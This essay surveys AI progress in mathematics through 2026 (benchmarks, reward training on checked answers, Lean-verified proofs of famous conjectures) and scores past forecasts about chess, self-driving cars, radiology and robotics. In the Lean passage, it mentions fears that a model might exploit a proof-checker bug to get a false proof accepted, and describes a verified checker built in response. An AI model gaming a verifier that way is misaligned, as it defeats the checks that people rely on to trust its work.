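Nearly everyone accepts a rough order of difficulty in mathematics: school exercises, contest problems for gifted teenagers, research questions, and finally conjectures that experts have failed to settle for decades or centuries. In 2021 the best AI systems solved about one in twenty hard school problems. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem.

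### From the MATH benchmark to Olympiad gold

MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, which researchers at Berkeley released in 2021. One problem asks for which values of $p$ the inequality

$$\frac{3(pq^2+p^2q+3q^2+3pq)}{p+q} > 2p^2q$$

holds for every positive $q$. The top of the fraction factors into $3q(p+3)(p+q)$. Cancelling $p+q$ and $q$ leaves $3(p+3) > 2p^2$, which is true when $p$ lies between −1.5 and 3. But if $p$ is negative, $p+q$ equals zero for some positive $q$ and the fraction has no value, so the answer is $0 \le p < 3$.

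According to SciLogs' *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, an average doctoral student in computer science got about 40% of these problems right, and the best models available when the problems were released got about 5%. By 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, is much harder. It sets six problems worth seven points each and requires full proofs. In 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of them. Live Science notes that their 28 points matched a silver medal, but that people first had to translate the problems into a special computer language. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems in ordinary English, solved five of the six and reached the gold-medal standard.

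Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a collection of unsolved problems, reports that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but that by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems written to be solvable only by top human experts.

### Training on answers that a program can check

DeepMind had improved AlphaGo by letting it play against itself and making the winner's moves more likely. Developers train language models on mathematics in a similar way, with a correct answer in place of a win. In one common version, the model writes $k$ solutions to the same problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives it a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each solution then gets an adjustment

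$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

Training makes the tokens of a solution more likely if its adjustment is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt gets an adjustment of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

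Because the reward depends only on the final answer, nobody has to show the model how to solve the problems. Training strengthens whatever habits tend to produce correct answers, such as testing small cases, rereading a line or giving up on a bad approach. These habits require writing more text, which is one reason models came to write long chains of reasoning.

Comparing final answers gives a lucky guess the same credit as a sound argument, and an open problem has no known answer to compare with. For research, a person or a machine has to check the argument itself. Teams of chatbots can do part of this. Nature covered a 2026 test on ten research problems in which a group from ETH Zurich did best, solving six with a system that checked and improved ChatGPT's answers.

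Proof checkers are far stricter. Lean, the leading one, is a programming language for writing mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that researchers can reuse any definition or minor result already written in Lean, so the work gets faster as the shared library, Mathlib, grows. Lean's result can also serve as the reward in training, which lets a model practise on proofs that have no numerical answer. In May 2026 George Tsoukalas and colleagues described an agent in which a language model proposes each step and Lean accepts or rejects it. According to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026), the agent solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of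 them.

A bug in the kernel could cause it to accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared a model might exploit one to avoid writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had never seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. He still wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false argument.

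Developers also ran many agents at once, which suits long jobs that divide into parts. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents to translate the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages, and the agents finished in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. But OpenAI's results of the same month showed that new proofs could be found without large teams of agents.

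### The open problems of 2026

At first AI made only small contributions to research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. From October 2025, AI tools also helped to get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved on a website that tracks them. Scientific American found that most of this help was literature search, in which a model located an already published solution. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

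Much bigger results followed from May 2026.

| 2026 | Problem | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture (1946) | Among $n$ points in a plane, does the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grow barely faster than $n$? | No |
| July | Jacobian conjecture (1939) | If a set of polynomial formulas can be undone near every point, can other polynomials undo it everywhere? | No |
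| September | Navier–Stokes problem | Do the standard equations for fluids always keep a smooth flow smooth? | No |
| November | Riemann hypothesis (1859) | Do all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line? | Yes |
| November | Exponent of matrix multiplication (1969) | How fast does the work of multiplying two grids of numbers have to grow with their size? | As $n^{9/4}$ |
| December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | If a smooth space matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously, does it also match it smoothly? | No |

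Within a week of OpenAI publishing the unit distance result, human researchers had adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, and others had verified it by the next morning.

The Navier–Stokes problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that only one of the seven had been solved before. An internal OpenAI model solved Navier–Stokes in September, with the result written out in Lean. Human experts were already close. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) records that, hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted progress he had made with Alpöge on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis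 Martínez-Zoroa had begun. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

The Poincaré result came on 4 December in six papers by an internal OpenAI model. GeekRadar covered them in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and proved the main result in Lean. The result concerns a different conjecture from Henri Poincaré's original, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003.

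OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the collection:

- OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. It counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of what it tried.
- Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the other proofs or their companions within days and repaired 14.
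- An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. That is too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents OpenAI had used before.

Most of the results came from a single prompt. Anderson (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* that anyone could now use this method by pasting an open problem into a leading model, adding a few words of encouragement and waiting an hour or two.

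The models seem to have gained a lot from knowing many fields. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. He found this trick, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart".

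### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula gives a good estimate of how many lie below any number $x$. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the error in that estimate to the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the complex numbers where the function equals zero. He conjectured that all of them, apart from a well-understood set, have real part ½. If he was right, the estimate is never wrong by much more than $x^{1/2}$.

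The Riemann hypothesis went from apparently out of reach to solved in a little over three months. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on 10 August 2026, reported that a staff member had asked Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from about 42% to 67%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may have been true of the particular technique, but it was no guide to how soon the problem would be solved.

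The October release included a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Earlier mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows toward the line with real part 1. For $x = 10^{16}$, the new result limits the error in the estimated number of primes up to $x$ to roughly 100 trillion. The full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 100 million. OpenAI did not get the 7/8 result from its usual three-hour procedure.

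On 20 November, after guiding Claude for months, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis and of a generalised version, written in 17 million lines of Lean. According to his account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem, then moved to a setting where he thought he could combine two ideas. Claude supplied a key step near the end. The proof is therefore joint work, and gives less evidence than the October release about what a model can do alone.

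Within a day, volunteers had checked the proof in four ways, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
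4. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche and another checker with a formal guarantee of correctness.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct, but hardly anyone can yet say why the hypothesis is true. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) is a digest of the reactions. In it, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio observes that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. The digest also covers a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI, which appeared on the same day. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

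### Two kinds of error about matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the schoolbook way of multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The trick also works on large matrices, because one can cut each into four blocks, treat the blocks as if they were numbers and then cut up the blocks in turn. Every doubling of $n$ then multiplies the work by seven, not eight, so the total grows as

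$$n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}$$

The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of $n$ that the number of steps needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices can approach. It cannot be below 2, since the answer alone has $n^2$ entries. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that decades of work brought the best known upper bound down to just above 2.37. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2, which would mean that multiplying two matrices takes hardly longer than writing them down.

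In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page proof, released on 24 November, that no method can do better. Leaving out constant factors, multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices takes a trillion steps with the schoolbook method, about three billion with the previous record and one billion with OpenAI's. A method with an exponent of 2 would have taken 100 million.

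Researchers could misjudge how long this problem would take to settle or what the answer would be, and only the first is a judgement about difficulty. Someone could have correctly predicted in 2020 that AI would settle the exponent in 2026 and still been wrong about its value, or suspected that it wasn't 2 and expected the problem to stay open for another fifty years. The mistaken belief that the exponent was 2 is easier to document than misjudgements of difficulty, because researchers stated it openly for decades but seldom seem to have predicted when the problem would be solved.

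Still, a wrong belief about the answer can distort a judgement of difficulty. People who expected the exponent to be 2 thought the record could fall by another 0.37, when it could fall by only 0.12, so finding the best method was a smaller job than it looked. They also had little reason to look for a proof that the exponent is above 2, which turned out to be half of the solution.

### Counting the resolved problems

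*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many had been resolved. The ranking was an attempt to avoid relying on lists of famous results, which can mislead because people remember the successes. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before the analysis was published on 2 December. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

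Measured in years of progress at the earlier pace, this jump is much larger than AlexNet's, which was about four to six years. Fewer than 32 problems were solved in 34 years, so solving 32 in half a year put mathematics more than 33 years ahead of its old pace. Old problems had been solved so slowly that any burst would look large by this measure, and the count includes solutions by people as well as by AI. But the rate was still sixteen times that of the best earlier year.

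The analysis also suggests that AI relies on counterexamples no more than people do. A counterexample is a single object that disproves a general claim, and others can often check it quickly once someone has found it. Many suspected that AI was mainly good at searching for such objects, because several of its best-known results, including the first two, were disproofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had achieved over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in the October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

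Frequent mention in papers measures how much mathematicians care about a problem. It says little about how hard they thought it was.

### Did the easiest problems fall first?

Models broadly progressed from school problems to contest problems, then to obscure Erdős problems, and only then to famous conjectures. Within research mathematics, though, the order is much less tidy.

The best test so far uses problems that one expert judged in advance to be interesting and difficult. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models $300 per problem and accepted only solutions in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

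Comparison with a broader list weakens this apparent support for Bloom's judgement. OpenAI's model tried 4,000 problems, and about 156 of its October results, or 4% of the problems tried, had complete Lean proofs. The problems that an expert had picked partly for being hard were therefore solved at about the same rate as a general collection of important ones. The comparison is loose, since the models and budgets differed and two successes are very few, but it suggests that success rates depend heavily on the choice of list. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%.

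OpenAI's model also failed on more than 90% of its 4,000 problems in the release that contained the quasi-Riemann result. Few mathematicians would have rated all of those problems harder than excluding zeros of the zeta function. Importance was no obstacle either, since the October results included 90 of the 500 problems on ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list that AI models ranked by importance. That 18% is twice the overall share of problems on which OpenAI reported some result.

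The order in which problems were solved probably reflects how much effort each received as well as how hard it was. Companies have good reason to spend more on a famous problem, and Alpöge spent months on the Riemann hypothesis, while many lesser problems got three hours of computing. Nobody had published a full difficulty ranking beforehand, so the order can't be compared exactly with expected difficulty.

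Some of the hardest-looking problems are still open, according to a November 2026 Yam News report on the seven Millennium Prize Problems. They include P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They also include the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem, which comes from particle physics. OpenAI has published partial results on both conjectures.

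### What mathematicians expected

In 2025 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent user of Lean, asked whether any AI system had ever told mathematicians something interesting that they didn't already know, and answered no. In July 2026, the morning after the Jacobian result, he told Fortune (2026), "It is a big day." The two remarks are consistent because the first described what AI had done so far and included no forecast, though readers could easily have taken it for one.

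Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, suggested in an interview with Epoch AI that AI's mathematical abilities could stay jagged, strong in some places and weak in others, for a long time. The October release fits that description fairly well, with a landmark result on the zeta function alongside thousands of failures. A forecast can therefore be right about the unevenness and still leave people unprepared for spectacular results.

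Others described their expectations only after the event:

- In August, Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that AI models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".
- In October, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction".
- Frank Calegari, a number theorist, called it a result that nobody had imagined proving without also getting the full Riemann hypothesis. His surprise concerned the mathematics as much as the machine. He had expected the two to fall together, and in fact they came six weeks apart.

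These statements are good evidence that people were surprised, but weak evidence of what date anyone would have predicted if asked. By September some had stopped trying to make predictions. Two months before the Riemann proof, Auffinger (2026) wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that no mathematician could predict where the field would be in two years, or even in three months.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revised his forecast for AI as a whole, largely because it had advanced so fast in mathematics. He published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* on 13 November 2026, a week before the Riemann proof. In it he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

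Patel's argument depends on how far other work resembles mathematics. AI research resembles it in one important way, because a program can often measure whether a new training method has lowered a model's error, although the experiment may take weeks and cost millions. Fields such as history and management have no equivalent of Lean, and people may disagree for years about whether a piece of work was right. Progress in mathematics is therefore better evidence for the first half of his forecast than for the second.

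## Tasks that proved harder than experts expected

The mathematical results of 2026 came sooner than almost anyone had expected, but two founders of AI had predicted something like them for 1967. Herbert Simon gave a lecture in 1957, written with Allen Newell, in which he listed four things he expected within ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them:

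- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

How late computers were in proving an important theorem depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s, but programs did not solve the most famous problems until 2026. Progress in chess is easier to judge because a match has a result.

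### The chess forecast of 1957

Simon admitted that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few", and the chess programs he mentioned handled only the rudiments of the game. Beating the world champion took computers four times as long as Simon had allowed. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the best program of 1957 at about 800 Elo points, a beginner's level. It dates the first program rated above every human to 2006, when Rybka was rated 2,902 and Kasparov 2,851. Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in a match, but that does not prove it had a higher rating. Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year over 49 years. To reach Kasparov's rating in ten years, they would have had to gain about 205 a year. The 1957 figure comes from a graph by Moravec that gives no source,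 but an error of a few hundred points would hardly change the comparison.

Chess programs improved steadily, at least from the 1980s. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* identifies only one jump in the ratings from 1984 to 2018, equal to four years of progress. It came in 2008, when the testers also moved some programs to faster computers. By the 1980s, a forecaster could have done fairly well by extending the trend. Simon couldn't do this because the first complete chess program appeared at about the time of his lecture.

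Simon misjudged only how hard the task was. His forecast could come true without anyone buying a chess program or trusting it with a life, so the only thing missing was playing strength. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second, and much of the forty years was spent waiting for computers fast enough to do that. *ComputerChess History*, written shortly before Deep Blue's victory, attributes the failed forecast to underestimating how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model electronically. That explanation seems wrong, since Deep Blue did not model human thought.

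### David Levy's bet

Eleven years after Simon's lecture, a chess player bet against a similar forecast and won. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes a party at an AI conference in Edinburgh in August 1968, where David Levy, the Scottish champion, beat John McCarthy of Stanford in a friendly game. McCarthy, one of the world's leading AI researchers, said a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500, more than half of Levy's yearly salary, that it would not. Their host, the AI professor Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Two more AI researchers later joined the bet against Levy, including Seymour Papert, who had planned the Summer Vision Project two years before.

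Levy won comfortably. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he saw no point in playing a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough. In 1978 he beat the mainframe program CHESS 4.7, and in 1984 he won a second bet by beating Cray Blitz. Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. McCarthy had expected a program to beat Levy within ten years of the first bet, but it took 21.

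Levy had studied computer science as well as chess, which put him in a good position to judge both sides of the question. His other forecasts about chess were mixed:

| When | Levy's judgement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | No program will beat me in a match within ten years | Right |
| 1973 | An electronic world champion belongs in science fiction | Wrong by 1997 |
| About 1974 | Computers will never play the ending of rook and pawn against rook | Wrong |
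| Mid-1980s | A program will first beat a reigning world champion in 1997 | Right |

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist, recalled hearing the third judgement in a hotel bar. He went up to his room, did some sums and realised that a computer could work out every position in that ending in advance and look up the right move in a table. Levy dismissed the idea the next day. Thompson then spent about ten years working on such tables.

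Levy based his 1973 remark, quoted in an author biography on PaperBackSwap, on "the lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades". He was probably right about the lack of conceptual progress, but existing methods kept getting stronger on faster machines. He had evidently accepted this by the mid-1980s, since he titled the article containing his 1997 forecast "When will brute force programs beat Kasparov?" Other experts were less sure, and a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

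### Driving, from the desert to the city

Forecasts about driverless cars can fail in more ways than forecasts about chess. The car may be unable to drive, it may drive well on ordinary days but dangerously around roadworks, or it may drive safely but remain rare because it costs too much or regulators refuse permission. In the first two cases the forecaster misjudged how hard driving is, since handling roadworks is part of the task, while in the third the mistake was about how widely the cars would be used.

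In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving in traffic as an example of work that would be hard to computerize. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to take in so much at once that Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for doing it. In March 2004, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The best one covered about seven of the 142 miles, which seemed to support their doubts.

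In October 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile course. DARPA held a third race in 2007, in a mock town, and by 2010 Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles, mostly on public roads, with a person ready to take over. Levy and Murnane had been too pessimistic about the basic skill of driving. They had looked for rules that people could write down, but much of the later progress came from programs that learned from examples.

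Company executives then made the opposite mistake and expected self-driving cars too soon. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) checked 20 predictions about self-driving that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. Brooks does not count a car as self-driving if it can call on a remote human for help, so a more lenient judge might treat some of these predictions as merely late. The executives also had investors to impress, so their promises are weaker evidence of what engineers believed.

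Forecasts about self-driving cars are still too optimistic. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive said that the company's taxi service in Austin, which had started with 30 cars, would grow to 500 by the end of the year. By November he was talking only of doubling the fleet, and each car still had an employee in the front seat.

### What a successful demonstration proves

A car that completes a drive has shown the skill, but passengers need to know how often it fails. Suppose failures happen at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which drops below 5% once $\lambda n$ exceeds 3. So $n$ miles without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than

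$$\lambda = \frac{3}{n}$$

By this reckoning, finishing the 132-mile desert course showed only that a car failed less often than once in 44 miles. American road crashes kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars did better. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Even at that pace the test would take more than a year, and no group of prototypes could have driven nearly that far.

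This is why impressive demonstrations misled people about driving. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed film of a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. He first rode in one of Google's cars on a Californian freeway in 2012, and Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, 38 years after the talk.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

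Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo reached 14 cities in September, as Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported, and carries more than half a million trips a week. California's regulator publishes detailed figures, which Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed for the third quarter:

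- Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day.
- Its cars had 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles, or 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact however slight.
- Remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, about four times for every 100 rides.
- The cars had no passenger on board for 47.9% of their miles.

The figure for remote help works out to about one stop every 200 miles. Brooks had written in January that such help was believed to come every few miles. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a count of stops may miss advice that staff give to a moving car, but the cars seem to depend on people much less than he suggested. This also weakens his defence of one of his own forecasts. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before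 2032. He conceded in 2025 that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, but declined to count it because people assist the cars remotely. Most passengers would count it, and by their standard he was about eight years too pessimistic.

Driverless cars still have trouble with rare situations. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that the state barred the company's driverless cars from all its freeways starting 11 November, and that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had also stopped them in May after similar incidents, and had recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software. Waymo said the November incidents on the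 freeway south of San Francisco caused no injuries or collisions. But the corrected software still failed in the same kind of situation, and the ban will last until the company shows that its cars can handle it.

Unusual situations also tend to come all at once. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, thousands of traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so waiting cars blocked junctions. A team large enough for an average day was far too small for that one, and months of good average performance would have given little warning of the problem.

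The promises about self-driving cars failed mostly because executives saw cars that could handle ordinary traffic and underestimated the work needed to make them reliable in unusual conditions. Slow adoption now adds to the delay. Waymo had aimed for a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, but the forecasting site FutureSearch expects the company's next announced figure to be about 650,000, partly because of the freeway ban.

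### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had built AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would be better than radiologists at reading medical images within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hinton's advice to avoid radiology was bad, because the profession was short of people. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in radiology, according to the magazine Works in Progress. The New York Times reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016.

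The forecast about skill has proved more accurate. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, with detection results published in 2025, software rated the risk in each set of X-rays, sent most sets to one radiologist instead of the usual two, and marked suspicious areas. This approach detected 29% more cancers than standard screening, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The trial compared radiologists with and without the software, so it cannot show how well the software would do alone.

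Breast screening also involves one main question about one kind of image. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI programs for radiology. Most look for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist may come across almost any disease in any scan. Programs can also lose accuracy at a hospital with different scanners or patients, much as image classifiers did when Recht and colleagues tested them on new photographs.

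None of this fully explains why hospitals wanted more radiologists. Radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and carry out procedures, and hospitals want a doctor to take responsibility for the diagnosis. If software makes each scan quicker to read, doctors may order more scans. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is partly fair, but he also underestimated how hard it is to cover the whole range of scans reliably. His conclusion about training posts failed mainly because he treated one skill as the whole job, and the number of radiologists is poor evidence of how well a program reads an X-ray.

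### Laundry and robot hands

Handling objects is the case closest to Simon's chess forecast, because robots still lack much of the basic skill. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median estimate of about six years until a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker. A robot at Berkeley had already folded 50 out of 50 towels in 2010, including some that were new to it, but it took almost 25 minutes on each. By 2025 several companies had shown robots folding clothes much faster, using networks trained on recordings of people guiding a robot's arms.

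Brooks points out that the hands in such videos usually just pinch things slowly, and that when humanoid robots handle objects in front of a live audience, a person is operating them remotely. He has seen none of them do things people do all the time, such as feel for an object out of sight or handle several small things in one hand. Some of the makers agree with him about the state of the art. Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoid robots to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s.

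The largest advance in practical gripping that Brooks reports is in suction grippers, which over eight years have become much better at picking items out of jumbled piles and now do it far better than any robot with fingers. Warehouses can use them because most packages have a flat surface to stick to, which a pile of shirts lacks. Homes are harder still. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He also had not seen a plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house. The food-delivery robots on some pavements need a person to load them, a customer to unload them and a remote operator to help when they get stuck.

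Brooks expects learning from data to disappoint for robot hands, because he thinks the usual training ignores forces and the weight of moving parts. Vision researchers were wrong to doubt learning before 2012, but the data is harder to get for hands. Fei-Fei Li could find millions of photographs online, while somebody has to record from scratch what fingertips feel as they hold a sleeve. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots. Most of his forecasts also take the form "no earlier than", so a long delay cannot prove them wrong.

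Slow adoption explains little of the delay. A robot that could clear a table, fold the washing and climb the stairs safely would find buyers, and investors have already put billions of dollars into building one. The 2016 estimate for laundry was too optimistic about speed and reliability, and probably about robots' skill with unfamiliar clothes. The conference panellist who doubted that a robot would put away the dishes within two years made a much better judgement. Two further forecasts will be easy to check. The head of one humanoid robot company says its machines will be in 10% of American households by 2030, and Brooks predicts that the robot hands people can buy will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" after 2036.

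## How expert forecasts have scored

Rémi Coulom's ten-year estimate for Go and Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists are well known largely because they turned out badly. Such quotations can't show how often experts are right, because hardly anyone keeps a list of the forecasts that came true. Since 2016, several groups have asked many people the same questions about what would happen by a given date, recorded the answers and scored them later.

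The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score. For $N$ questions it is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that a program will win a major poker tournament within a few years, 50% that a robot will fold laundry as well as a shop worker, and 10% that a program will match the best entrants in a hard mathematics contest. If only the poker forecast comes true, the score is

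$$\frac{(0.9-1)^2 + (0.5-0)^2 + (0.1-0)^2}{3} = 0.09$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016, two or three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. One part covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each person considered four tasks chosen at random, so between 24 and 52 people judged each task.

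A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. That definition leaves out cost, demand and regulation, so the answers are almost entirely judgements of difficulty.

Levermore (2023) scored the answers of those who had named years. In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, he looked for public evidence that a program had done each task. He allowed a year for the work, so he used the respondents' probabilities for five and a half years after the survey. By his count, machines had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and the researchers had expected about nine. He thought the true number could be from 7 to 15.

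The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. If they had predicted waits one and a half times as long, their score would have worsened to 0.26 according to Levermore's summary, or 0.27 according to the body of his article. Dividing their predicted waits by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. Their timing was therefore about right on average, partly because their errors cancelled out. Programs learned to write text and code sooner than the researchers expected, but progressed more slowly than expected in games and robotics.

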